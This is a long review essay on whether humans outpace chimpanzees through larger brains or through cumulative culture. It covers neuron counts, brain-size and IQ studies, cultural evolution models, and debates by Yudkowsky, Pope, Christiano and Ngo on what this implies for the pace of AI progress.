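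The evidence on whales is disputed. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, examined brain sections from ten long-finned pilot whales under a microscope. They estimated that the neocortex has an average of 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice as many as similar methods find in humans, and concluded that the number of neurons cannot explain why humans are cleverer than whales.

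*Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) used the suspension method on half of one minke whale's brain and estimated 3.2 billion neurons in its whole cortex. An earlier microscope study had estimated 12.8 billion. The table combines the 2025 paper's figures with the elephant count.

| Species | Brain mass (g) | Neurons in the cortex (billions) |
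|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 4,619 | 5.6 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 |
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues blame the earlier figure on sparse sampling. That study used 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain. But a small sample makes an estimate less precise and does not by itself make it four times too high, so this explanation is incomplete. Their better argument is that 3.2 billion neurons fits the pattern among the whale's hoofed relatives, such as the giraffe. That pattern would also give a pilot whale about 3 billion, but they did not count a pilot whale's neurons.

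Even with an agreed count of whale neurons, it would be hard to compare whales with apes. There is little solid behavioral evidence on their relative intelligence, and a whale neuron may do less than a primate neuron. Neurons in the minke whale's cortex have fewer branches and fewer points for receiving signals than those in a giraffe's.

The table is also some evidence against the view that the human brain is a typical large primate brain. The formula that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use for primates predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons in a brain of human mass, about 50% more than people have. Humans have about 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, in a brain just over three times as heavy.

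Crows and parrots, by contrast, do well with tiny brains. In one of the tests used by MacLean et al., an animal learns to take food from the open ends of an opaque tube. The experimenter then swaps in a transparent tube, and the animal has to resist reaching straight for the food through the wall. Kabadayi and colleagues gave this test to three species of the crow family. As Chappell (2016) recounts in *Bird brains*, ravens did as well as chimpanzees, whose brains are more than 25 times as large. Among the birds, those with larger brains did better, but brain size did not predict performance between birds and primates.

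Neuron counts make this less puzzling. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reports that parrots and songbirds (which include crows) have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. But *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) gives 2.17 billion as the highest neuron count for a songbird's pallium, the region that includes the cortex in mammals and its counterpart in birds. Chimpanzees have about three times as many.

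The tie may have occurred because the tube test is too easy to separate capable species. That probably isn't the only reason, because *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found that ravens also matched great apes on a wider set of tasks. Chappell suggests that small, tightly packed neurons may let bird brains process information faster, which would be an advantage of design rather than neuron count.

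Some researchers doubt that any single count can rank species. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that an animal's behavior can't be inferred from its number of neurons, because neuron numbers predict cognition too noisily. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* objects to treating parts of the brain as onboard computers that differ between species mainly in capacity. These criticisms are strongest for distant relatives such as birds and apes, and weaker for closely related species, in which larger brains generally go with better performance.

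### Larger brains among people

Brains differ much less in design between people than between species, so comparing people comes closer to testing size alone. In *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences*, Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues (2015) pooled 88 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ.

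Two studies of UK Biobank, a large health project with British volunteers, found similar correlations between brain size and test scores. *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?* (Nave, Jung and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.19 with a short reasoning test in 13,608 people, after adjusting for height, social background and other factors. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) combined four tests into a measure of general ability and found 0.28. The second figure is probably higher partly because several tests measure ability more reliably than one.

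A correlation of 0.24 means that people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average have IQ scores that average 0.24 standard deviations above the mean. IQ scales have a standard deviation of 15 points, so the expected difference is 3.6 points (0.24 × 15). Brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24 squared), so many people with small brains outscore people with large ones.

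The relationship between brain volume and IQ in these studies may not hold for much larger brains. One standard deviation of volume is roughly a tenth of the average, so doubling a brain's volume would add about ten standard deviations and, if the relationship stayed linear, 36 IQ points. But nobody in these studies had a brain near that size, so the data don't show whether it would stay linear. A doubled brain would also need different wiring and perhaps a different balance between its parts. And IQ scores reflect a person's rank among other people, so it is unclear what a score far beyond the human range would mean.

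Even within the normal range, the correlation may not measure the effect of extra volume. Yudkowsky, who put it at about 0.3, noted that better nutrition or fewer parasites in childhood could produce both a larger brain and a higher score. Men generally have larger brains than women, but Deaner pointed out that there is no consistent difference in IQ. If volume raised scores regardless of body size or anything else about the brain, men should score higher.

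Comparing siblings removes many of the differences between families. In *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (2019), Lee, McGue and colleagues did this with brain scans from 1,022 people and found that the sibling with the larger brain tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.18 after correction for measurement error. They found a correlation of 0.19 in a second sample of 2,698 people, using head circumference instead of scans. Earlier studies of siblings had found no such link, but each had fewer than 100 participants.

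Lee and colleagues also examined genetic data. Variants associated with a larger skull volume tended to be associated with more years of education, but many variants associated with education had no link to skull volume, as one would expect if brain size were one of many causes of ability. This evidence is indirect, since years of education also depend on motivation and family circumstances, and an illness that affects only one sibling could still produce a link between brain size and ability within families. A small causal effect still seems likely. At a correlation of 0.18, a difference of one standard deviation in volume would correspond to about 2.7 IQ points.

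### Does extra ability keep paying at the top?

Above some level of ability, being cleverer might not help people achieve more. The best-known test of this is the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in 1971. In the study, 12- and 13-year-olds took the SAT, a college entrance exam meant for students several years older. Children in the top 1% tend to get nearly everything right on tests for their own age, but their SAT scores varied widely.

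In *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005) spent 20 years following nearly 2,000 children in the top 1% of ability. Those with higher scores at 13 were more likely to earn doctorates, patents, high incomes and tenure at leading universities, so there was no sign that ability stopped mattering even within this group.

It is harder to tell whether the gains shrink. *When Lightning Strikes Twice* (Makel, Kell and colleagues, 2016) studied 259 people from a similar program who had scored in the top 1 in 10,000. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 9% held patents and 4.3% had tenure at research-intensive universities. *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) found that 4.1% of 1,650 people from the top 1% in mathematics had tenure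 at a major research university by about age 50.

The two tenure rates are almost the same, although the cutoff for the first group is about 20 IQ points higher. That could mean returns diminish, but the first group was also ten years younger, included people selected for verbal ability, and had only about 11 tenured professors at such universities. Clever people may also choose careers outside academia, and tenure does not distinguish an average professor from one who transforms a field.

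Ability alone doesn't explain the top scorers' higher achievement either. The children came from talent searches, which probably reached ambitious families more often than others, and some took accelerated courses because of the searches. Universities also use tests like the SAT to choose students, so a high score can bring opportunities even when the extra ability makes little difference to the work.

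None of these studies measured brains. Yudkowsky rejected the idea that von Neumann is evidence of enormous returns to a slightly larger brain, even though von Neumann's output was out of all proportion to any difference in brain size. Some ordinary people already have brains 25% larger than average, and they are not superintelligent. Under the linear relationship from the meta-analysis, a brain that size would add about nine IQ points, far too few to explain von Neumann's output.

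Yudkowsky concluded that factors other than brain size can greatly increase scientific productivity. He is probably right, but von Neumann is a single case, remembered because he was so exceptional, and his output also depended on his education, his colleagues and the problems open to him. If he was more productive partly because of how his brain was organized, a brain of ordinary size could think much better than most do. But nobody knows what that organization was, or whether it could be improved further.

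## Did humans pull ahead through smarter brains or through shared knowledge?

Von Neumann, like every mathematician, learned most of the mathematics he used from other people. People get most of their knowledge this way, so humans may be ahead of chimpanzees more because they can learn from others than because of what one brain can work out alone. Stout and Hecht (2017), in *Evolutionary neuroscience of cumulative culture*, sort the explanations into two groups. On individual-cognition accounts, evolution made each human more intelligent, so people invented more and could master harder skills. On cultural accounts, evolution made humans unusually good at learning accurately from one another, so knowledge could build up over generations.

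Supporters of both accounts agree that learning from others saves effort, but disagree about whether only humans copy accurately and how much difference accurate copying made. If individual humans became vastly better at solving problems, then making the brain three or four times as large and improving its algorithms produced very large cognitive returns. But if humans mainly became better at copying, much of their lead comes from knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations, and is weak evidence about the returns to improving a single brain.

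### How knowledge builds up

Cumulative culture consists of knowledge and skills that people pass on and improve until no individual could have invented them alone. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, give the example of the keel on West Greenland kayaks. When guns arrived, Inuit hunters could not fire them from a kayak, because it veered off course before they could aim. In 1824 Jens Reimer, a prominent hunter, tried trailing a line behind his kayak, then fastened a partly submerged board to the stern, like a ship's rudder. The board was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made crude copies, hid them under the waterline out of embarrassment, and found they could shoot from their kayaks. Another fifty years of small improvements produced the modern keel.

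Small improvements are much easier to find than large ones. A small random change to a fairly good bow has about an even chance of making it better, while a large one will probably ruin it. Someone who inherits a good bow can therefore make a better one than someone who starts with a branch.

Copying has to be accurate because mistakes destroy earlier improvements. Suppose each generation adds one unit of know-how and passes on 90% of its total. The total stops growing at ten units, when each generation loses as much as it adds. In this simple calculation, a small gain in accuracy, from 90% to 99%, raises that limit to 100 units, while doubling the number of new ideas raises it only to 20.

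Some skills must be copied more accurately than others. Stout and Hecht describe experiments in which successive makers improved paper planes and spaghetti towers, even when they saw only earlier makers' finished products. Harder tasks may require copying the maker's actions. For most behaviors, nobody knows how accurate the copying has to be.

Copying also doesn't help a population if its only benefit is to save people the effort of learning for themselves. When imitators are rare, they get useful information without having to discover it, so they have more offspring and become common. But then many of them copy other imitators, and their information is more likely to be out of date or to come from somewhere with different conditions. Imitators keep spreading until they do no better than those who learn for themselves, and by then the population is no better off than if nobody had imitated.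 Boyd and colleagues conclude that copying has to help the population produce new knowledge, which it can do if people copy only when learning for themselves is hard, or if they copy successful people and combine what they learn. A hunter might copy the shape of the best local bow and the sinew plaiting of a neighboring community, and end up with a better bow than either without inventing anything.

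### Human brains without local knowledge

The psychologist Steven Pinker and others think humans spread across the world because they can improvise. They say people reason about cause and effect, and use mental models to devise tools, traps and poisons suited to where they live. Boyd and colleagues reply that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in the Arctic.

Their main example is Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone died of starvation and scurvy. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbor means "lots of fat". They knew how to find and ambush seals at breathing holes, and how to build snow houses that stayed at 10 to 20 °C inside. The Norwegian explorer Roald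 Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He and his crew survived after he learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals and make skin clothing.

A population can also lose such knowledge, as the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland did after an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of their older, more knowledgeable members. For about 40 years the survivors had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows, although they remembered that such things had existed, and their numbers fell. When migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back in about 1862, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once and their population grew.

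These cases are good evidence that a human brain is not enough, because the people who failed had the same kind of brain as those who succeeded. Franklin's men were ill, though, and perhaps had lead poisoning, which probably made it harder for them to invent anything. Larger brains also cannot explain the part of the human lead gained since the late Ice Age, because people have gone from stone tools to the Moon landings in that time with no rise in average brain size.

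But Franklin and Amundsen were both human, so comparing them does not show how much a human brain contributes. In two winters, Amundsen learned to survive in the Arctic, which no chimpanzee could have done.

### Toddlers, apes and puzzle boxes

Experiments that give apes and children the same demonstrations come closer to testing that contribution. Henrich and Tennie's *Cultural Evolution in Chimpanzees and Humans* describes a study with eight tasks, each with two solutions. Two-year-old children and 36 chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and bonobos watched a member of their own species. Some saw a complete solution, others saw failed attempts, and others saw only the end result. The children copied to some extent in all three conditions. The other apes showed copying only after a complete demonstration, only when the researchers pooled repeated trials, and only in one of the two sets of tasks.

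In other experiments, an adult opened a puzzle box using some plainly unnecessary actions. Children copied every step, while chimpanzees mostly skipped the useless ones and opened the box more efficiently. Skipping steps works only if the learner can tell which ones matter. Boyd and colleagues give the example of taboos in Fiji that stop pregnant women from eating fish species that often contain toxins. The women give quite different explanations for the taboos, so they probably benefit without knowing why. This readiness to copy also spreads useless and harmful ideas.

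Some of the difference between humans and apes may be in motivation rather than ability. Van Leeuwen and colleagues let chimpanzees discover their own way of exchanging tokens for food, then let them see most of their group using another. The chimpanzees kept to their own method, but switched when the other one earned five times as much food.

Upbringing also matters. According to Henrich and Tennie, apes raised and intensively trained by people are generally better at learning from others than apes in ordinary captive groups. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues that humans acquire much of their ability to learn from others the same way they acquire other skills. She calls these abilities "cognitive gadgets" and, according to *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations*, thinks small changes to an ape-like mind were enough to start the process. *The Cultural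 Evolution of Human Nature* says she extends this argument to language and to understanding what other people think.

If Heyes is right, a toddler's lead over an ape comes partly from two years among people, and the experiments overstate the difference in their brains. This seems plausible for some skills, since children learn their native language from others. But an ape raised by people never catches up with a human child, so the brains must differ in some way that matters for learning.

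### When did tools become too hard to invent alone?

If culture rather than individual ability drove the growth of the human brain, cumulative culture should be about as old as that growth. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, tried to date the start of cumulative culture by counting the steps needed to make stone tools. They compared these counts with those for tools made by other primates, by inexperienced people and by striking stones at random.

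Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports that toolmaking took one to six steps from 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago, within the range of the comparison tools. It took four to seven steps from then until about 600,000 years ago, and five to 18 afterwards. Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins probably depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago.

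Brains had already grown a good deal by then, and the second burst of growth in Gingerich's series of skulls had begun shortly before. So cumulative culture might explain the later growth, but something else probably started the earlier growth.

That conclusion depends on stone tools being a fair sample of what hominins knew. Wooden tools rarely survive, and knowledge of plants and animals leaves almost no trace. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, reports systematic bone toolmaking by 1.5 million years ago and definite use of fire by 780,000 years ago. So 600,000 years ago is better read as the latest likely starting date than as the start itself.

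Claudio Tennie and others defend a late date for the start of cumulative culture, arguing that apes and early hominins did not copy know-how at all. A young ape might learn from others that a nut is worth cracking and which stones to use, but it would work out the technique for itself. *Clarifying Misconceptions of the Zone of Latent Solutions Hypothesis* places the start within the last half-million years and describes this as compatible with Heyes's view. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* allows a somewhat earlier start, between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when hominins began attaching stone points to wooden handles, which is very hard to learn by watching.

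In support of the late date, Snyder and colleagues found in 2022 that people who knew nothing about stone toolmaking could reinvent all the techniques of the Oldowan, a toolmaking tradition that began about 2.9 million years ago. But the participants had modern brains, so the experiment does not show that a hominin with a brain half the size could have done the same.

*A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap between dated Oldowan sites in Africa long enough to suggest that hominins had forgotten how to make stone tools. This does not settle the question either, because we would expect an unbroken record whether each generation copied the last or the techniques were easy enough to reinvent.

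### Did culture make brains larger?

Culture could have driven at least the later growth in brain size by giving brains more to learn. If a hominin's companions know a great deal, a larger brain can help it learn more from them and have more offspring, even if its brain's algorithms stay the same. In Yudkowsky's explanation, by contrast, better algorithms made extra brain tissue worthwhile.

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, tested this idea in a simulation. A larger brain puts the simulated animals at a disadvantage, but it can also hold more useful knowledge, which helps them survive and reproduce. Animals can learn alone or from others. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten animals that know nothing and learn only by themselves, and runs for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years at human generation lengths. Muthukrishna and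 colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if an animal with an average brain had less than one chance in a thousand of acquiring the average amount of knowledge alone.

In most runs of the simulation, the animals kept learning mainly on their own. Cumulative culture appeared only under narrow conditions, including nearly perfect copying, because animals gain nothing from copying others who know nothing useful. When the animals already learned from each other at the start, copying accuracy above about 85% was enough for cumulative culture under a wide range of conditions. Once knowledge began to accumulate, it favored larger brains and better copying, which allowed more knowledge to accumulate.

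The simulation also produced a correlation of 0.72 between brain size and learning from others among species that rely mainly on social learning. The real figure for primates is 0.69, or 0.36 after allowing for how closely the species are related. This match is only modest support, because cleverer primates tend to do better at almost everything, and the same correlation would appear if general intelligence had evolved first. The simulation also caps an animal's knowledge at its brain size, so it was bound to link accumulating knowledge with larger brains. People have since got around that limit by specializing, so no one has to know everything.

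### Do larger populations keep more skills?

Cumulative culture may depend on the number of people as well as how well each one learns. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) tries to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost valuable skills over about 8,000 years, after rising seas cut them off from Australia.

In the model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in a population of N. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by α, but results vary with a spread of β, so a few learners surpass the person they copied. The average skill then changes in each generation by −α + β(0.577 + ln N). A larger population is more likely to include a learner who surpasses the best person by luck, and the next generation can copy that learner. If α is seven times β, the population needs about 600 learners to avoid losing skill. For a harder skill, with α nine times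 β, it needs about 4,500. A shrinking population would therefore lose its hardest skills first.

Each extra learner also helps less as the population grows. The benefit depends on the logarithm of the number of learners, N, so going from 1,000 to 10,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

Some evidence fits the model. Boyd and colleagues note that other Pacific island groups apparently lost canoes, pottery and the bow and arrow. Henrich and Tennie cite several studies, including Kline and Boyd's 2010 work on Oceania, that link the size and connectedness of societies to the complexity of their tools. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) reports that, among 40 farming and herding groups, those with larger populations had more kinds of tools for getting food, and more complex ones.

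Mark Collard was also a critic. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), he, the philosopher Krist Vaesen and two others argued that the archaeological record does not support such models. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) summarizes two of their objections: no data show that modern human behavior emerged while populations were growing, and the Tasmanian record does not match the models' predictions.

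*Expanding the causal menu* reports that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of running out of food predicts the complexity of tools better than population density does. It also quotes a review by Collard and colleagues in which more than two-thirds of the tests of the population hypothesis failed to support it. These failures don't rule out the hypothesis, because Henrich's model depends on how many people learn from each other, which a count of inhabitants may measure poorly. Nobody can count the learners in a prehistoric society, so the hypothesis is hard to test where it matters most. The Polar Inuit case shows that a small group can lose skills when the people who have them die, but the evidence that population growth made human culture complex in the first place is much weaker.

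### If other animals accumulate culture too

Accumulation may not be what makes human culture special. Morgan and Feldman (2024) argue in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that other species also have accurate transmission and cumulative change. Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) gives some of the evidence. Humpback whale songs spread between groups and become more complex over time. Young leafcutter ant queens carry fungus from their mother's colony to start their own, and over millions of years this fungus has become genetically different from wild fungus. Chimpanzees have been learning to use tools for thousands of years, perhaps millions.

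The ants are a weak example of accumulated knowledge, because much of what has accumulated is in the fungus's genes. The whales are a better example, but a song can become more complex without helping a whale do anything new.

Morgan and Feldman think the difference is that human culture is open-ended, meaning it can keep changing without reaching a limit. They suggest that other animals' cultures stop developing because the animals can't easily imagine long sequences of actions or goals within goals. Morgan's example is making breakfast for his sons. He has to fetch the pots, cook the ingredients and serve the food, and each task has its own steps that he must do in the right order.

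If this is correct, human culture became so powerful because an individual ability changed what people could learn from each other. The explanation would then be partly individual and partly cultural.

### Why the gap is hard to divide

Brains and culture probably shaped each other throughout human evolution. In the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues, social learners evolved larger brains when their ancestors had been good at learning alone, because those ancestors had discovered more that was worth copying. Brains and culture can also affect each other within a single life. Key describes work by Erin Hecht and colleagues in which people with stronger connections beneath one part of the frontal lobe were better at making Stone Age hand-axes. Training in toolmaking also changed the structure of related connections.

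Archaeology rarely shows which change came first. A hand bone of *H. erectus* from 1.42 million years ago has a small projection that steadies the hand when it grips a large tool. The projection may have made heavy hand-axes possible, or hand-axes may have favored people who had it. Key calls this circular causality and expects it to be hard to resolve without more detailed evidence.

The available evidence shows that the human lead required both a human brain and inherited knowledge. Franklin's men had human brains but lacked the local knowledge, while apes raised by people were exposed to human knowledge but couldn't master most of it with their brains. We can't tell from this evidence what share of the lead comes from each, because the benefit of a better brain depends on how much there is to learn. A better memory for procedures would have helped a hominin little if its companions made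 tools in six steps, and much more if they used 18.

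## Was learning to accumulate knowledge a gain that can be had only once?

Suppose that most of the human lead did come from shared knowledge. There is then an argument that nothing like it will happen again:

1. Most of the human lead over chimpanzees came from accumulating knowledge, and only a small part from what one brain can work out alone.
2. The ability to accumulate knowledge is a threshold, and humans have already crossed it.
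3. Beyond the threshold, accumulating knowledge more efficiently brings much smaller gains than crossing it did.

The conclusion is that larger brains or better algorithms will not bring another gain of that size.

Yudkowsky set out a version of this argument to answer it. He accepted that the more human achievement we attribute to shared knowledge, the less we can attribute to better brains. Someone who explains nuclear weapons by the invention of writing, for example, can't also count those weapons as evidence of what a larger brain can do.

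One of the objections he then considered is that brains and communication only work together. Even if a device could copy skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, chimpanzees would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. The reply is that no single human brain could have discovered electricity and put it to use either. Speech and writing let thinking accumulate across populations and centuries, and if no more inventions of that kind remain, the great human gain was mostly a one-time event.

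The next objection is that humans may have only just crossed the threshold. People can talk, but they can't transfer a complete skill from one mind to another, or make thousands of Einsteins who read each other's thoughts. AI systems might be able to do both. In Yudkowsky's terms, humans could be 1% over the threshold rather than 99%. The reply is that the first 1% may be worth more than the rest.

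### How much is the first 1% worth?

Yudkowsky illustrated that reply with a population of 100 million, whose achievements depend on the largest amount of thinking that any one person can build on. He gave no formula, but a simple one fits his description. If each of N people does one unit of thinking, and a fraction c of it is available to everyone else, then any one person can draw on at most 1 + c(N − 1) units.

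With 100 million people, the total is 1 if nobody shares anything, about 1 million if everyone shares 1% of their work, and about 99 million if everyone shares 99%. Going from no sharing to 1% therefore multiplies the total by about a million, while going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by only about 99. A thousand people who share 1% have a total of about 11, which is more than 100 million people have if they share nothing. But a thousand people who share everything have a total of 1,000, far less than 100 million people have if they share 1%.

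This result depends heavily on the starting point. Chimpanzees learn some things from one another, so suppose they share 0.01% of their work instead of nothing. In a population of 100 million, the total is then about 10,000. Going from there to 1% multiplies it by 100, which makes the two steps about equally large. The result also depends on whether we compare ratios or differences, since the second step adds 98 times as many units of work as the first.

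The result can reverse if knowledge passes down through generations instead of between people alive at the same time. If each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a share c of its total, as in the earlier know-how example, the total levels off at 1/(1 − c).

| How knowledge adds up | c = 0 | c = 1% | c = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared among 100 million people | 1 | about 1 million | about 99 million |
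| Handed down through generations | 1 | 1.01 | 100 |

In the second row, the first 1% adds almost nothing, and nearly all the gain comes as transmission approaches 100%. Going from 99% to 99.9% would bring another tenfold gain. Real societies both share knowledge and hand it down. If people share a proportion c of what they know with each other and hand down the same proportion, the first step still brings about a millionfold gain, but the second brings about a 9,800-fold gain.

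Yudkowsky noted that his example would also be a poor model of a uranium pile, where impurities that absorb neutrons can keep the reaction from growing. Suppose ideas behave the same way, and each would lead to two more if it reached everyone who could use it. If 40% of ideas reach those people, each leads to only 0.8 new ones on average, and the process dies out after about five ideas in total. At 60%, each leads to 1.2, and the number keeps growing. The threshold is 50%, so someone at 1% is still below it.

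*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman, 2025) derives the shape of the curve from a model of learning instead of assuming it. In the model, learners estimate the frequencies of three outcomes, whose true values are 70%, 20% and 10%. Each learner sees one outcome, updates its estimate and sends a compressed version to the next learner. The capacity of the channel between them, measured in bits, determines how accurately the estimate is passed on.

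After 20 generations, chains of learners with a communication capacity below about seven bits did worse than a single learner starting from nothing, because the messages were more misleading than informative. Between about seven and nine bits, small increases in capacity greatly improved the estimates, and beyond that, more capacity made hardly any difference. So a small improvement in communication could have produced a large gap between humans and chimpanzees without any large change in individual minds.

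The flat part of the curve seems to support the claim that gains shrink after the threshold, but it also reflects how little there was to communicate. Prystawski and colleagues allowed about 8,000 possible messages, so 13 bits were enough to send any of them exactly. A richer subject would need more bits before the curve flattened. The model therefore gives a good reason to expect a threshold somewhere, but it can't show whether human language is near the flat part for subjects like physics or medicine.

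### Printing and other thresholds

Yudkowsky's last objection was that the printing press, and the industrial revolution after it, seemed to bring returns well above those of speech or writing. He asked why that would happen if speech had already brought most of the gains from sharing knowledge.

Printing is good evidence that humans had not finished crossing the threshold when they began to talk, but weaker evidence that they still haven't finished. In the first row of the table, if printing had raised the share of work that people could use from 1% to 99%, their total would have grown about a hundredfold and little would have remained to gain. The effect of printing is also uncertain, because the industrial revolution began about three centuries after printing spread through Europe, and much else changed in between.

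Printing also didn't change anyone's brain. If it brought large returns, they came from sharing knowledge, so they don't show that a larger brain or a better algorithm would bring the same. But printing does suggest that AI systems could gain a lot by sharing knowledge better than people do, even if they are no cleverer.

Yudkowsky pointed out that every improvement is a one-time gain in some sense, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and he saw no reason why such gains should stop with humans. He could believe that humans had crossed real thresholds, but he doubted that such a young species was 99% over one of them, rather than 10% or 0.03%. He was also extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds were in the past. Humans still can't, for example, upgrade their own brains or carry out very long chains of reasoning without errors.

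A list of things humans can't do is a good reply to anyone certain that no large gains remain. But it gives little idea of how large the remaining gains are, because it doesn't show how much each ability would be worth. Yudkowsky also admitted that records of past growth can hardly confirm or refute a claim about one-time gains.

### Pope's explanation of the human jump

In a prize-winning 2023 essay, the AI researcher Quintin Pope proposed a cause for the sudden rise of humans and argued that it does not apply to AI. He was responding to people who expect a "sharp left turn", in which AI systems suddenly become much more capable in many fields at once and existing methods of keeping them aligned with human aims stop working. People who expect this turn often cite human evolution as a precedent.

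Pope's explanation starts from the fact that brains learn much faster than species evolve. In most species, what an animal learns is lost when it dies. Only its genes carry over, and natural selection changes those slowly. Pope assumed that a brain updates twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation. If culture saves one in 10,000 of them, it keeps more than 100,000 updates in the time natural selection takes to make one. On this account, human abilities rose sharply once learning could build up across generations, even though individual brains had been improving smoothly.

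The figure of 100,000 is only a rough illustration. It counts one brain update as equal to one generation of selection, although Pope thought brain updates were probably worth more. It also assumes the saved updates are all new. Most of what children learn from their parents is what the parents learned from theirs, so the real rate of accumulation could be much lower.

Pope argued that AI training has no comparable waste that a sudden change could recover. Developers spend most of their compute training one large model, not breeding millions of small ones and deleting what they have learned. They often train new models from scratch, but each uses much more compute than the last. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest, so saving all their training would add little.

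The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objected that a precedent can still be informative when we know what caused it. If humans had built a civilization through slow, steady gains over millions of years, people would reasonably expect AI to develop more gradually, so he argued that humans' quick rise must be some evidence for faster AI development. Mowshowitz also thought that AI systems could repeat the human mechanism. He compared AI systems helping with AI research to humans working out how to train other humans, and AI systems looking for new training data to parents choosing what to teach their children.

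Pope replied that an observation can't favor one theory over another if both predict it. Someone who believes that learning systems generally tend to make sudden jumps would expect humans to have made one, but so would Pope, because culture suddenly released about a billion times more learning than evolution had been using. The rule that more learning brings more progress predicts both a sudden jump for early humans and a continuation of current trends for AI. Mowshowitz agreed that the human jump would not be evidence if causes specific to evolution had made it inevitable, but he did not think Pope had shown that they did.

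Pope is right about how evidence works, so the dispute is over whether his explanation of the human jump is correct. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit thought it was somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on what they learn in many ways, such as teaching and imitation. In parts of a monkey's cortex, about 10% of the neurons respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which looks like a good basis for copying. If monkeys already had the means to pass on more learning, and doing so was so valuable, it is odd that they didn't evolve to do it.

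Pope answered that these other channels are already full, so they give each generation only a fixed head start over what its genes provide. Human culture, he argued, can carry more and more, so it raises the rate of progress as well as the starting level. Kulveit replied that the monkeys' neurons suggest plenty of spare capacity, and that animals probably don't pass on more because the benefits don't outweigh the disadvantages.

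Kulveit suggested that culture may be a different kind of process, not just a wider channel. An old telephone line can carry far more information than a voice call uses, and a modem at each end makes that capacity usable without changing the wire. Symbolic language might similarly have let brains use capacity they already had. If so, the gain came from discovering a particular trick, and nobody can rule out that AI systems will discover another.

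Nobody has settled how human culture took off, so Pope has not shown that the human jump is irrelevant to AI. But he has shown that it is much weaker evidence for a second jump than it first appears, because at least one plausible explanation of it would not apply again. This is a weaker claim than the numbered argument's conclusion. If Pope is right, we can learn little from human history about the returns to better minds, but those returns could still be large. He thought progress might become very fast if AI systems contributed to AI research.

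### Was evolution selecting for useful reasoning?

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a separate reason in 2018 not to expect AI to repeat the human jump. Evolution selected chimpanzees for having offspring, not for technology, science or passing on knowledge. Because it hardly selected for those skills, simple changes could well have made chimpanzees much better at them. A group that shares knowledge does very well in the long run, but selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from teaching the next generation. Selection also can't favor a skill because it will matter later.

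Christiano argued that a trait tends to improve smoothly while it is being selected for, but can change very quickly if it wasn't selected for before. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so he expected usefulness to rise without a sudden jump. He still expected the rise to be fast, with AI transforming the world within a few years.

If Christiano is right, the gap between chimpanzees and humans overstates what improving a brain can do, because part of the gap came from using an existing brain for a different goal. A developer who has pursued that goal from the start can't make the same gain by switching to it.

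In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo found this plausible but not fully convincing. He considered three explanations for why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave roughly 45% odds to Christiano's explanation, that evolution did not directly select for it. But he gave roughly 40% to the possibility that advanced culture isn't very useful to a species until its general and social skills are nearly human, and 15% to the possibility that it is too complex to evolve without those skills.

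Ngo supported the 40% figure with work by Lewis and Laland on copying accuracy. Raising each learner's chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles how long the skill survives on average. So a modest improvement in memory or attention could make culture much more valuable. But the number of skills a species can keep might still rise gradually, because learners would copy easy skills such as catching fish reliably long before hard ones such as building houses.

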